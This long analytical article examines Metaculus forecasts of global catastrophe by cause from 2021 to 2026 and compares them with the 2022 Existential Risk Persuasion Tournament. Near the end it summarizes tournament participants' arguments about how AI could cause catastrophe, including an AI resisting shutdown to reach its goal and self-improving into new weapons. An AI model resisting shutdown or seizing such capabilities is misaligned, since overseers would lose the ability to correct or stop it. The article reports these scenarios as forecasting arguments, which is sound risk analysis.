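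In the comments on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, Benjamin Todd used a similar sum to ask about dangers other than the five named causes. The accuracy-weighted forecasts for the five causes added up to about 14%. Todd thought this was also the overall forecast, but someone from Metaculus replied that the overall figure was higher.

People who forecast on the original five questions may have treated them as a nearly complete list, since that was how the series looked for its first three years. Scaling every share by the same factor ignores this history. There are two other ways to handle it:

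- Accept the late questions as they are, and let the original five causes divide the remaining 70.4%. AI's share drops to 25.7%, and its implied probability to 7.7%.
- Distrust the late questions because so few people answered them, and give everything outside the original five the 4% that is left. AI keeps its 35%, and its implied probability stays at 10.5%.

### Why the shares add up to more than 100%

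Scaling the shares down makes sense only if they should add up to 100% and something has inflated them. Some explanations for the excess meet both conditions, but others would mean that the original shares were right and that scaling makes them less accurate.

#### Different people answer each question

Users choose which questions to answer, and they may choose the dangers that worry them most. Suppose a hundred users give AI 60% and engineered organisms 20%, and another hundred give AI 20% and engineered organisms 60%. If everyone answers both questions, the average will be 40% for each. But if each group answers only the question about its main worry, the average will be 60% for each, and the two will add up to 120% without counting nuclear war.

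This kind of self-selection is a good reason to scale if it inflates every share by about the same factor, but it may not. If only the AI question attracted especially worried people, scaling would leave AI's share too high and the others too low. The AI question did attract the most forecasters, but the extra ones could just as easily have been skeptics.

A commenter on *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* pointed out that people who are more interested in existential risk are also more likely to forecast on it. This bias could raise the overall forecast as well as the shares, and scaling does not correct the overall forecast.

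#### Medians need not add up

The medians for different causes can add up to more than 100% even when each person's shares add up to 100%. Suppose three people divide 100% among three causes. The first person gives 50% each to the first and second causes, the second person gives 50% each to the first and third, and the third person gives 50% each to the second and third. Each cause then has two answers of 50% and one of 0%, so its median is 50%, and the three medians add up to 150%. The mean for each cause is a third, so the means add up to 100%. Means always add up to 100% if the same people answer every question and each person's shares add up to 100%.

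Switching from medians to means increases the excess, so the use of medians does not explain it. In autumn 2024 the mean shares were 40.2% for AI, 30.3% for nuclear war on Metaculus, 29.4% for engineered organisms and 18.5% for climate change. These four add up to 118.4%, compared with 93% for their medians. A minority of very high forecasts pulls each mean above the median, so using medians hides part of the inconsistency.

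#### Small probabilities tend to be too high

A user who thinks nanotechnology has almost no chance of causing a catastrophe may still enter 1% or 2%, because tiny probabilities are hard to tell apart and a round number feels safer. People also tend to overestimate the parts of something when they judge them one at a time. A user forecasting on the pandemics page does not have to take percentage points away from AI or nuclear war, as someone filling in all seven shares at once would.

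Rounding up can't account for the whole excess. Natural pandemics, climate change and nanotechnology together have a share of 17%. Even if the true share for each were zero, the other four causes would still add up to almost 109%.

When rounding up is the problem, the correction should mainly reduce the small shares. If nanotechnology's true share is 0.5% and users have rounded it up to 3%, scaling reduces it only to 2.4%, while wrongly cutting AI's share by seven percentage points.

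#### Two causes can share one catastrophe

An engineered pathogen that an AI system helped to design might count under two questions. In that case the shares should add up to more than 100%, and scaling them down to 100% would be a mistake. If a quarter of catastrophes had two qualifying causes and the rest had one, the correct total would be 125%, almost exactly the forecasts' total.

This overlap has also come up in other forecasts. One member of Samotsvety estimated the chance of a very deadly war within ten years at about 60% if AI far more capable than humans arrives in that time and about 25% if it doesn't. The same forecaster said that a takeover by misaligned AI might be hard to classify. Someone with those views could reasonably give high shares to both AI and war.

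Overlap doesn't affect the implied probability of any single cause, so AI's 10.5% could be correct. But the implied probabilities shouldn't be added, because the total of 37.7% would count some catastrophes twice.

#### There could be more than one catastrophe

Two separate catastrophes before 2100 could also push the correct shares above 100%, even if each had exactly one cause. This could explain most of the excess. If the causes are independent, meaning that a catastrophe from one makes a catastrophe from another neither more nor less likely, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

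1 − (1 − 0.105) × (1 − 0.081) × (1 − 0.078) × …

with one bracket for each of the seven causes. Using the unscaled implied probabilities, this comes to 32.4%, only slightly above the overall forecast of 30%. Lowering the probabilities just enough to make the two agree gives AI about 9.6%.

Besiroglu's post also combined the causes by assuming they were independent, but he warned that this assumption was probably inappropriate, since one catastrophe could make others worse. For example, a collapse of governments after a nuclear war might make it easier to release a pathogen. The opposite is also possible, because an AI catastrophe that killed nearly everyone would leave little opportunity for a second disaster. The question titles also refer to "a global catastrophe", so many users probably had a single event in mind, in which case the close match between 32.4% and 30% is partly luck.

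#### Choosing between the two figures

Self-selection is some reason to scale all the shares, and rounding up is a reason to reduce the small ones. Overlap and repeated catastrophes are reasons to leave the shares alone. All four probably contribute, but how much each contributes can't be determined from the published forecasts.

For AI, it is sensible to quote both results, about 8% with scaling and 10.5% without. The unscaled figure is better for considering AI alone, especially if the reader wants to include disasters in which AI was one of two causes. The scaled figures are better for a chart that divides the overall 30% among the causes, because each catastrophe should appear there only once. The choice matters far less than the disagreement among forecasters.

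### Multiplying again for near extinction

By the same rule, the chance of near extinction from a cause is its implied probability multiplied by the forecast on the follow-up question about a 95% fall in population. The table uses the unscaled figures from autumn 2024, except that the follow-up forecast for other risks comes from a later reading of Metaculus. The table omits natural pandemics because Besiroglu's results include no near-extinction figure for them.

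| Cause | Implied probability of a catastrophe | Chance that it reduces the population by 95% | Implied probability of near extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 10.5% | 65% | 6.8% |
| Other risks | 6.2% | 23.9% | 1.5% |
| Engineered organisms | 8.1% | 8% | 0.6% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.9% | 46.9% | 0.4% |
| Nuclear war | 7.8% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 1.5% | 1% | 0.02% |

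In the forecasts, AI is only modestly more likely than engineered organisms or nuclear war to cause a catastrophe, but it accounts for about 70% of the total probability of near extinction. Nanotechnology is as likely as nuclear war to cause near extinction, although a nuclear catastrophe is almost nine times as likely as a nanotechnology one. Forecasters evidently think that a nuclear war would leave many survivors, and that a disaster with AI or self-replicating machines might go on to kill almost everyone.

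These results are even less certain than the ones for catastrophes, because they depend on a third forecast. In 2025, the AI follow-up question had a median of 50% and quartiles of 15% and 87.5%. Multiplying the three medians from that time gives a 6.6% chance of near extinction from AI. The three lower quartiles give 0.3% and the three upper quartiles give 34%, about a hundred times as much.

The follow-up forecast can also change quickly. By August 2025 the community prediction on Tamay Besiroglu's question about AI and a 95% fall had dropped to 22%. Replacing the 65% in the table with 22%, and changing nothing else, would lower the estimated chance of AI causing near extinction from 6.8% to 2.3%.

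## Tracking how the forecasts moved from 2018 to 2026

By mid-2026, forecasters on Metaculus thought AI was more likely to cause a catastrophe than they had in early 2021, but less likely than at the start of 2025. This is based on the community prediction, the median on the question pages. The Metaculus Prediction, which weighted users by past accuracy, has a shorter history, from 2021 to 2023. It also rises for AI, but it falls for nuclear war and engineered organisms, while the community prediction implies a modest rise for both.

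### Three tables of the Metaculus Prediction

Besiroglu (2019), in *Ragnarök series*, published results a year after the questions opened. His forum post *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* later gave three tables that can be compared cause by cause. The first appeared on 10 February 2021, and he replaced it on 19 June 2022 and again on 24 September 2023. The first table is no longer in the post, but an audio version includes it. The first table's figures are consistent with the total of about 14% that Benjamin Todd mentioned on 4 May 2021.

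Each figure is the chance of a catastrophe from that cause by 2100.

| Cause | February 2021 | June 2022 | September 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 3.99% | 3.06% | 6.16% |
| Nuclear war | 4.18% | 1.87% | 2.86% |
| Engineered organisms | 4.18% | 2.21% | 1.52% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 1.71% | 0.51% | 0.00% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.57% | 0.17% | 0.02% |
| Other risks | – | 1.36% | 1.52% |
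| Natural pandemics | – | 0.51% | 0.62% |
| At least one catastrophe, all listed causes | 13.9% | 9.3% | 12.2% |
| At least one catastrophe, original five causes | 13.9% | 7.6% | 10.2% |

The last two rows combine the causes as if they were independent. For all the causes in September 2023, the calculation is 1 − 0.9384 × 0.9714 × 0.9848 × 0.9848 × 0.9938 × 0.9998, or 12.2%.

The first table predates the questions on natural pandemics and other risks, so the bottom row, which covers only the other five causes, is the fairer comparison. That total fell by almost half in sixteen months, and in September 2023 it was still about a quarter below its 2021 level. Of the five, only the AI forecast ended higher than it began. It rose by 3.1 percentage points between the second and third tables, slightly more than the net rise for all seven causes combined.

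The text of the current post puts the chance of a catastrophe at about 17% if the causes are independent, but none of the three tables gives that result. The figure could have come from the overall question, where the Metaculus Prediction in May 2021 was above 14% but below the community prediction of 24%. However, Besiroglu presents the 17% as a combination of the separate causes.

The post also still says that nuclear war and engineered pathogens are the most likely causes of a catastrophe. They led in the first table by about 0.2 percentage points, but AI had overtaken both by June 2022. By September 2023, the figure for AI was more than twice that for nuclear war and four times that for engineered organisms. Besiroglu's 1.9% figure for near extinction is also out of date. It fits the June 2022 table, while the newest table gives about 3.7%.

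The post labels its June 2022 figures as the estimates from when Besiroglu first posted it, but he posted it sixteen months earlier. The forecast for nuclear war started at 4.18%, fell to 1.87% by June 2022, and has since risen to 2.86%, so a reader who trusts the label will miss the earlier fall.

The three tables also give near-extinction figures for AI, which went from 1.88% to 1.56% and then 3.39%. Dividing each by the chance of an AI catastrophe gives the chance that such a catastrophe would kill nearly everyone, which was 47%, 51% and then 55%. That chance changed fairly little, so the near-extinction figure rose in 2023 mostly because forecasters thought an AI catastrophe was more likely. For nuclear war, the same calculation gives 7% in 2021 and 2% in 2023.

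### How to date a saved question page

Readings of the community prediction come mainly from copies of question pages that web archives and search services have saved. The date a copy was stored is only the latest possible date for its reading, because a service can store an old copy again long after the figures on the live page have changed.

One copy of Tamay Besiroglu's overall question, for example, has a storage date in June 2026 and shows a forecast of 35%, with 413 forecasters. That forecast is best treated as dating from the end of October 2025. Metaculus displays recent news articles beside its questions, and the articles on this copy are from 28 and 29 October 2025. A page loaded in June 2026 would very probably have shown newer ones.

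A reading can be no older than the newest article shown with it and no newer than its storage date. The number of forecasters helps to narrow that range, since it normally only goes up. Two copies of the overall question have storage dates in November 2025, but one shows 351 forecasters and the other 394. A copy from 20 October 2024 shows 347, and one from 11 August 2025, with news articles from the same week, shows 398. The copy with 351 forecasters must therefore be from soon after October 2024, and the one with 394 from shortly before August 2025.

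The forecaster counts can also be used to estimate dates roughly. Between October 2024 and August 2025, the overall question gained a forecaster about every six days. At that rate, it would have reached 351 in mid-November 2024 and 413 in early November 2025, within about a week of the date that the news articles suggest. People don't join at a steady rate, so these estimates could easily be several weeks off.

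The dating method matters most for the newest reading of AI's share, which is 25% from 468 forecasters. That reading comes from a Metaculus page with a storage date of 21 June 2026 and no news articles to help date it. The AI question had 384 forecasters on 25 March 2025 and 410 on 11 August, a gain of about one every five days. At that rate, the count would have reached 468 in mid-June 2026, so the reading is probably about as recent as its storage date.

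The earliest readings come from an archive of forecasts from several websites, and their approximate date can be inferred from the file's columns. *Updated code to fetch and save all options* (NunoSempere, 2021) changed the columns on 18 February 2021, and *Daily update* (NunoSempere, 2021) was using the new ones by 10 March. The readings use the old columns, so they are probably from before 18 February and almost certainly from before 10 March. This makes them close in date to Besiroglu's first table.

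### The community prediction from 2021 to 2026

The table multiplies the overall forecast by AI's share at each point. Where the two questions have no readings from the same date, it uses the overall forecast from the nearest date.

| Date | Overall forecast | AI's share | Implied probability for AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2021 | 25% | 23% | 5.8% |
| September–October 2024 | 30% | 35% | 10.5% |
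| Early 2025 | 33% | 40% | 13.2% |
| February 2025 | 35% | 36.9% | 12.9% |
| March 2025 | 35% | 30% | 10.5% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 28% | 9.8% |
| June 2026 | 35% (October 2025) | 25% | 8.8% |

The 33% and 40% forecasts have no exact date, so they could be from slightly before or after the February one. The 35% forecast is from a copy with 368 forecasters, which dates to about February based on the rate at which new forecasters joined.

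The overall forecast rose from about 25% to 35% over these years, but not steadily. It was 24% in May 2021 and 36% on 4 March 2024. By October 2024 the forecast on Tamay Besiroglu's question had dropped to 30%, and it returned to 35% in early 2025. The forecast in October 2025 was no higher than in March 2024.

AI's share rose by about half between early 2021 and autumn 2024. Without community readings from 2022 or 2023, we can't tell when most of that rise happened. On Metaculus, the share then fell from 36.9% on 22 February 2025 to 30% a month later. The overall forecast has stayed at 35% since about February 2025, so the decline in AI's implied probability since then, from 12.9% to 8.8%, comes entirely from the fall in its share.

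Most of the decline was among people who had given AI a very high share. In February 2025, the middle half of forecasts ran from 15% to 75%. By August, the range on Metaculus was 13% to 54%, a drop of 21 percentage points at the upper end and only 2 at the lower end.

The follow-up forecast, that an AI catastrophe would reduce the population by 95% or more, fell even further. It went from 65% in autumn 2024 to 25% around July 2025 and 22% that August, while the implied probability of an AI catastrophe fell only from 10.5% to 9.8%.

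The other causes have fewer readings. Each cell below gives the cause share, with the implied probability in brackets. The overall forecast was 25% in the first column, 30% in the second and 35% in the third.

| Cause | Early 2021 | Autumn 2024 | Mid to late 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 23% (5.8%) | 35% (10.5%) | 28% (9.8%) |
| Nuclear war | 27% (6.8%) | 26% (7.8%) | 22% (7.7%) |
| Engineered organisms | 24% (6.0%) | 27% (8.1%) | 22.8% (8.0%) |
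| Climate change or geoengineering | 10% (2.5%) | 5% (1.5%) | 10% (3.5%) |
| Nanotechnology | 3% (0.8%) | 3% (0.9%) | 2% (0.7%) |
| Natural pandemics | – | 9% (2.7%) | 9% (3.2%) |
| Other risks | – | 20.6% (6.2%) | 20.6% (7.2%) |
| Total of shares | 87% | 125.6% | 114.4% |

In early 2021 nuclear war had the largest share and AI the third largest. By autumn 2024 AI was clearly first. A year later all three shares, for AI, nuclear war and engineered organisms, had fallen, and AI's lead had narrowed. AI's share in June 2026 was 25%, slightly above the last reading for engineered organisms, which was 22.8% in November 2025.

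The implied probabilities for nuclear war and engineered organisms hardly changed between autumn 2024 and late 2025, because the higher overall forecast made up for their smaller shares.

The shares also became more consistent with one another. Their total fell from about 126% in autumn 2024 to 114% a year later, or 111% with the June 2026 reading for AI. Most of the drop came from the fall in AI's share.

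#### Comparing the two histories

In early 2021, the two ways of combining forecasts gave fairly similar results. For AI, the community prediction implied 5.8% and the Metaculus Prediction 4.0%. For engineered organisms the figures were 6.0% and 4.2%, and for climate change 2.5% and 1.7%. The community prediction was higher each time, but less than twice as high.

The Metaculus Prediction and the community forecast then diverged. For engineered organisms, the Metaculus Prediction fell by almost two-thirds by September 2023, while the community's implied probability was a third higher in autumn 2024 than in early 2021. The nuclear war forecasts diverged in the same way, but by less. The end dates are a year apart, so events in between could explain some of the gap, but opinion would have had to change very sharply in one year to explain all of it. More probably, the forecasters with the best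 records had become less worried than the rest, or extremizing had widened the gap.

The community prediction for an AI catastrophe rose by a factor of 2.3, to 13.2% in early 2025, then lost more than half of that increase by June 2026. The 3.99% in Besiroglu's first table comes from a separate forecast history, so comparing it with the 13.2% would make the chance appear to have more than tripled.

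### Why the Metaculus Prediction fell and then rose

The forecasts for all five original causes fell between February 2021 and June 2022: by 23% for AI, 47% for engineered organisms, 55% for nuclear war, and 70% for both climate change and nanotechnology. A drop in the overall forecast alone would have reduced them all by the same proportion, so the causes' shares must also have changed, with AI's share rising.

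The two new questions, on natural pandemics and other risks, account for only a little of this decline. Together they had 1.9% in June 2022, while the five original causes had lost 6.8 percentage points between them. Forecasters may have moved some probability from the original causes to the new ones, but most of what the original causes lost does not appear elsewhere in the table.

News about war doesn't explain the figures well. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and its leaders made nuclear threats, yet four months later the forecast for nuclear war was less than half its 2021 level. The drop in the overall forecast can't have hidden a growing fear of nuclear war, because the nuclear forecast also fell relative to those for AI and engineered organisms. The nuclear forecast did rise by half over the next fifteen months, while the war continued, but if the invasion caused that rise,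 it's odd that it had no visible effect in the first few months.

News about AI is a much better candidate explanation for the doubling of AI's figure between June 2022 and September 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. That May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. A general increase in pessimism would have raised the figures for the other causes too, but the figure for engineered organisms fell by almost a third. AI's share must therefore have risen sharply, at least among the forecasters whose predictions counted most.

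Of the explanations for changes in the series, AI progress has the most support, but that support comes only from timing. Two tables fifteen months apart aren't enough to separate the effect of better AI systems from the effect of public warnings about them. The number of predictions had also more than doubled from the nearly 2,000 counted in the first version of Besiroglu's post.

### Why AI's share fell after early 2025

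AI systems kept improving quickly in 2025 and 2026, while AI's share dropped from nearly 40% to 25%. If progress made forecasters more worried in 2023, it's hard to see why it would have made them less worried two years later. Some may have found the newer systems easier to control than they expected, but forecasters left almost no written reasons. The AI question went from 40 comments in autumn 2024 to 45 in June 2026, while 100 more people forecast on it.

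Most forecasters evidently did not become more worried about another cause on the list, which would also have lowered AI's share. Only climate change gained much, and its implied probability rose by just two percentage points between autumn 2024 and late 2025. The shares for nuclear war and engineered organisms fell.

#### How much new forecasters could matter

A change in who was forecasting is a stronger possibility, because the community prediction gives much more weight to new forecasts. Metaculus' *FAQ* describes it as a consensus of recent predictions. The site numbers each user's latest forecast, from 1 for the oldest to N for the newest, and gives forecast n a weight proportional to e^√n. With 384 forecasts, the newest 25 or so have half the total weight, and the newest four have about a tenth.

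Only four people joined the AI question between 22 February and 25 March 2025, when the share fell from 36.9% to 30%. Four low answers would usually barely move an ordinary median of nearly 400 forecasts, but with Metaculus's weights they could have lowered the median to about 32%, which is most of the observed fall. This estimate assumes that the earlier forecasts were spread evenly between the lower quartile and the median. A few existing users could have had the same effect by revising their forecasts, since a revised forecast counts as new.

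The weights matter even more over longer periods. Between August 2025 and June 2026, the AI question gained 58 forecasters. Forecasts made or revised in those months must have more than three-quarters of the total weight in the June 2026 reading, and forecasts from autumn 2024 or earlier have less than a tenth. The 2024 reading of 35% and the 2026 reading of 25% are therefore almost like results from two separate polls, and the difference could mean that people changed their minds or that different people answered.

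In February 2025, Metaculus reported record numbers of new forecasters, with more than 17,000 competitors in a contest run with the investment firm Bridgewater and more than 3,000 in one run with the blog Astral Codex Ten. Very few of them seem to have reached the Ragnarök questions, since the AI question gained only about a dozen forecasters between autumn 2024 and late February 2025. A dozen is still enough to affect the forecast, but we don't know whether these newcomers were less worried about AI than earlier forecasters.

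The follow-up forecast also fell, from 65% to 22%. Because two questions about AI moved in the same direction, pure chance is a little less likely to be the explanation. But a user forecasting on one question can easily click through to the other, so the same few people could have moved both.

#### Withdrawals and news

Metaculus also changed its rules on old forecasts during this period. By February 2025, it allowed users to withdraw forecasts they no longer wanted to update, and on 18 June it used its *News* page to announce changes to automatic withdrawal. The June announcement came too late to explain the fall from 36.9% to 30%, which had ended by 25 March. Removing the oldest forecasts would also have little effect, because they already have almost no weight. Users with high recent forecasts could have lowered the median by withdrawing them by hand in February or March, but there is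 no evidence that they did.

The best match between a news event and a change in the forecasts involves climate change. On 23 October 2024, Metaculus displayed three articles about climate disaster beside a related question, two of them about the possible collapse of Atlantic Ocean currents. The climate share was then 5%. It rose to 9% by January 2025 and later settled at 10%. The news may have contributed to the rise, but alarming articles about the climate appear in most months, and the number of comments on the question stayed at 52 throughout. Only four more people had forecast, and on that question the newest four forecasts have about an eighth of the weight.

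Frightening headlines may have little effect on the forecast for the overall question. In August 2025 the question appeared beside Daily Mail articles that predicted fifteen years of dystopia and the inevitable collapse of civilization, but the forecast was 35% before, during and after that month.

The histories of individual users' forecasts would show better than any of these comparisons whether opinion really changed. AI's share may have fallen because people who had forecast on the AI question in 2024 later lowered their own figures, which would be a real change of opinion, or because they left their forecasts alone and newcomers entered lower ones. The newest reading is from June 2026, so it can't reflect later events.

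## Comparing Metaculus with the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had to explain their forecasts, argue about them for months and compete for prizes, unlike the people who forecast on the Ragnarök questions. The XPT's superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 9.05%, close to the 9.3% in Besiroglu's June 2022 table. But they disagreed with Metaculus forecasters about the most likely cause, and the tournament's experts put the total chance more than twice as high.

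### How the tournament worked

Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, planned the tournament with Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research first identified superforecasters. When they applied for funding in 2021, many people were citing one person's estimates, from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, and Karger and Tetlock could find no systematic survey to check them against. Karger describes this in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), and adds that the team spent about six months writing definitions.

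The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was originally called the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament. Its recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for explanations good enough to change other people's views.

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar reverses these numbers, which must be a slip, because the same post reports answers from 88 superforecasters on the AI question. Williams reports that 89 of them completed a survey before the tournament began.

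The superforecasters had either received that label in earlier research or finished near the top of later tournaments run by the company Good Judgment. The tournament recruited experts through advertisements, university departments, research labs and organizations that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement. These percentages come from the full report, as quoted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

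The tournament had four stages:

1. Each participant forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts from all the fields, and everyone could revise.
3. The organizers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and asked for new forecasts.
4. Each team looked at the forecasts of other teams and updated again.

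Participants gave written reasons for their forecasts at every stage, and produced more than five million words. Everyone had to answer the main questions about catastrophe and extinction, and also received a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions on subjects such as AI spending and the state of democracy. Each team wrote up the best case for its median forecast, along with the arguments for going higher or lower.

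The tournament's organizers worried that months of discussion about catastrophes from pathogens might produce useful ideas for an attacker, so they asked about these only in surveys before and after the tournament, with no written reasons. The published pathogen forecasts come from the later survey, which 73 superforecasters and only seven biorisk experts completed.

### How reciprocal scoring works

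Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting contests suit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. Forecasters in 2022 could not be rewarded for being right about 2100, so for dates after 2030 the XPT used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say.

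Suppose a participant called Gita is forecasting an AI catastrophe by 2100:

1. She gives her own forecast, 6%.
2. She predicts what the two groups will say. Her guess is 3% for the superforecasters and 8% for the experts.
3. The organizers compare her guesses with the groups' actual forecasts, which had medians of 2.13% and 12%.
4. She missed by 0.87 percentage points for the superforecasters and by 4 for the experts. Someone who had guessed 2% and 11% would get a better score.

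Gita's own 6% isn't part of the comparison, so an unusual opinion doesn't lower her score. To predict both groups well, she has to understand the arguments that persuade each of them. If she expects careful people to end up near the truth, looking for the truth is also a good way to predict them. The weakness is that the scoring doesn't penalize a mistake everyone shares. If both groups overlook a danger, a person who predicts this gets full marks.

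Participants with the best reciprocal scores tended to give lower probabilities of an AI catastrophe. The median was 1.82% for superforecasters in the top fifth, compared with 2.13% for all superforecasters, and 3% for AI experts in the top fifth, compared with 12% for all AI experts. The AI experts' median was almost six times the superforecasters' overall, but less than twice as high among the top scorers, who may be better forecasters.

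Five AI experts are a small sample for that conclusion. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they may already know each other's views. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, so an expert whose own forecast is 3% is more likely to guess close to the superforecasters' 2.13%. The method may therefore select experts who agree with superforecasters, whether or not they are more accurate.

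### The forecasts for each cause

The table gives the median chance of a catastrophe by 2100, next to the Metaculus Prediction from the same summer.

| Cause | XPT superforecasters | XPT experts in that field | Metaculus Prediction, June 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 3.06% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 1.87% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | Above 0.8% | 2.21% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.51% |
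| Any cause | 9.05% | 20% (experts in all fields) | 9.3% |

The Metaculus total also includes climate change, nanotechnology and other risks. The tournament's questions about human-made catastrophes covered only AI, nuclear weapons and biology.

The superforecasters' estimates are consistent with one another. Their four causes add up to 7.93%, and they gave another 0.05% to causes outside human control, such as asteroids. That leaves about one percentage point of their total forecast for causes the organizers didn't ask about. On Metaculus, the cause shares in autumn 2024 added up to about 126%. Largely the same people answered all of the tournament's questions, which probably made their estimates more consistent.

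Dividing the AI forecast by the total, AI accounts for about 24% of the superforecasters' total and 60% of the experts'. But nuclear weapons then account for the other 40% of the experts' total, which leaves nothing for pathogens. These figures don't fit together because they come from different groups of experts. The 12% for AI comes from 30 AI experts, the 8% for nuclear weapons from 13 nuclear experts, and the 20% total from experts of every kind. The AI experts may have had a higher total in mind. If theirs was 25%, for example, AI would account for 48% of it. The 60% is therefore only a rough guide, although experts clearly gave AI a larger share of the risk than superforecasters did.

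Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI was more likely to cause extinction (0.38%, compared with 0.074% for nuclear weapons). When surveys asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear risk first only in the survey after the tournament, when they were asked to divide $50 billion as if nothing were yet being spent. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin.

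### How Metaculus compares

In June 2022, the Metaculus Prediction's total of 9.3% was close to the superforecasters' 9.05%, but the two ranked the causes differently. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as one from AI. The Metaculus Prediction had AI ahead of nuclear war by a factor of 1.6, close to the experts' ratio of 1.5. It also made engineered pathogens four times as likely as natural ones to cause a catastrophe, while the superforecasters put natural pathogens slightly ahead.

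The totals also come from different calculations, since the superforecasters forecast theirs directly and the 9.3% combines forecasts for seven causes. One good reason to expect similar totals is that the Metaculus Prediction gave extra weight to people with accurate records, which superforecasters also have. But that also means the two groups could share blind spots.

The forecasts shown on Metaculus were much higher. In a July 2023 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander put the site's overall forecast in the summer of 2022 at 30%, more than three times the superforecasters' total and one and a half times the experts'. Differences in wording can't explain the gap, because Metaculus offsets deaths with births, which if anything makes its threshold harder to reach. Alexander suggests the forecast was higher because Metaculus is especially popular with rationalists, an online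 community in which many people worry about existential risk.

Metaculus users were not worried about AI above all in 2022, although one would expect them to have been if that were so. Alexander puts the site's estimate for an AI catastrophe in summer 2022 at 6%, which was half the AI experts' figure and a fifth of the site's 30% total for all causes. AI made up a slightly larger share of the superforecasters' total. Metaculus users were more worried than the superforecasters about every cause, and their total exceeded the experts' because of causes other than AI.

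By July 2023, according to Astral Codex Ten, the overall forecast had reached 38% and the estimate for AI 15%, so AI's share of the total was about 39%, up from 20% the summer before. Alexander doesn't explain how he got the AI estimates, but they are about what multiplying the community predictions would give. His figures date from between the community figures for early 2021 and 2024, and they suggest that most of the rise in AI's share happened in the year when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

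#### An outdated figure in the tournament's own comparison

Hadshar's post on the AI results compares the XPT forecasts with earlier estimates in a table that lists Metaculus at 3.99% for an AI catastrophe by 2100. That number comes from Besiroglu's February 2021 table. He replaced it in June 2022, while the tournament was still running and more than a year before the institute published its results in July 2023. The post's 1.9% for near extinction is also out of date, since the June 2022 table had 1.56%.

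The old figure of 3.99% makes Metaculus's estimate of the risk from AI almost twice the superforecasters'. The correct 2022 figure, from one Metaculus aggregate, is 1.4 times theirs. In July 2023, when the post was up, the other aggregate, shown on the Metaculus question pages, implied about 15%, or seven times the superforecasters' figure. Williams avoids part of this problem in a similar comparison for pathogens by labeling the Metaculus figure with its year, 2021.

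### What divided the groups on AI

Superforecasters and experts mostly agreed that AI would become very capable. The experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, to exist in 2046, and the superforecasters expected it in 2060. The experts expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050. The two groups' dates differ by only 12 to 14 years on questions that run to 2100.

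AI experts and superforecasters differed far more about how such systems would affect the world. Karger reports in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris that AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. Superforecasters gave it 2% or 3%. The superforecasters seem to have imagined capable AI spreading slowly through the economy while regulators and companies kept control of it.

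A survey after the tournament also helps show how much the arrival date matters. It asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can cheaply replace human labor or transform the world about as profoundly, exists by 2070. Under this assumption, the superforecasters' median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The starting medians differ from the main results because they cover only people who answered the survey. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times afterwards, so most of the disagreement would remain even if both groups agreed that AGI was coming.

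The teams' written reasons, which Hadshar summarizes, have more detail on the remaining disagreement.

Participants with low forecasts often argued that killing so many people would be too hard. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes. Another compared these isolated people to raccoons, which an AI would have no reason to exterminate because they pose no threat to it. These are good arguments against extinction, but an AI catastrophe could kill 10% of humanity without reaching any remote villages. The experts' forecast was almost eight times the superforecasters' for extinction and almost six times for a catastrophe, so the difficulty of reaching isolated people can explain only a little of the gap between the two groups.

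Some teams thought that an AI would find it hard to kill even 10% of people. They argued that people would fight back and that AI would help the defenders too, for example by speeding up work on vaccines. Others replied that an AI might improve itself until it could invent weapons nobody has thought of, and that one careless developer would be enough for this to happen.

Participants also disagreed about motive. Skeptics asked why an AI would have ill intent, or why it would compete for resources on Earth when there are far more in space. The worried participants didn't think ill intent was necessary. In their scenarios, an AI resists being switched off because that would stop it from reaching its goal. People might also die as a side effect. One team imagined an AI that removes oxygen from the air to stop metal from corroding, and another an AI that cools the planet to suit its computers.

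Participants also disagreed about whether people would give AI so much power in the first place. Those with low forecasts expected governments and companies to see the danger and keep AI away from critical systems, while those with high forecasts expected them to use AI there anyway because it would be more efficient. This disagreement is about how institutions behave, so knowledge of machine learning gives the experts no obvious advantage in settling it.

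### What divided the groups on nuclear war

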